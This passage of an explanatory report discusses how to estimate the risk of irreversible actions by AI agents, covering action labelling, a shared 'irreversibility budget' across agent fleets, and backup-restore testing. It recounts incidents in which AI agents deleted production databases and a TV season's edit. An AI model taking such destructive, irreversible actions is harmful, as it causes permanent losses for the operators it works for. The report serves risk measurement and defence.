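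The 0.8% includes irreversible actions that the operator wants, so it is not an error rate. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually intended. If one in 10,000 irreversible actions were a mistake that caused a permanent loss, the hazard would be 0.8 in a million per call. An agent making 1,000 calls a day would then cause such a loss about once every three and a half years. The one in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody has published the actual rate.

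Anthropic's AI model, Claude, assigned the labels, and it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also judged each call in isolation, which seriously limits how well the labels measure recoverability. Deleting a database is reversible if a backup exists, and deleting the backup does no immediate harm if the database is intact, but doing both loses the data. The same action can also have different results in different software. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab could bring back the text in a plain text box but not in a more elaborate editor.

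*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes charging every irreversible action to a budget shared by a whole fleet of agents. In its tests, checks on individual actions approved every action, yet the fleet exceeded its risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept every correctly charged run within the limit. But the paper leaves open how to set cautious charges that account for how actions depend on each other, so the method still needs the missing risk measurements.

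### Why some deleted data came back

Accident reports can't be used to estimate a hazard either, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without an accident, and many accidents may never become public. Even well-known cases have uncertain details. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says that the PocketOS agent used an access key for Amazon's cloud service, while other accounts describe a Railway token.

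The incidents are more useful for showing what recovery depended on. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway could still restore it. In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). The backups saved only part of the data. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The producers lost months of work.

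In each case, the size of the loss depended on which copies survived, and operators can test which would survive without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. They can delete a test copy of the database using the agent's own permissions, see which backups are left, and try to restore from them. To show with 95% confidence that a restore works at least 99.9% of the time, they need about 3,000 independent restores without a failure. At one a day, that takes just over eight years, but automated tests of ten minutes each, run back to back, could finish in three weeks.
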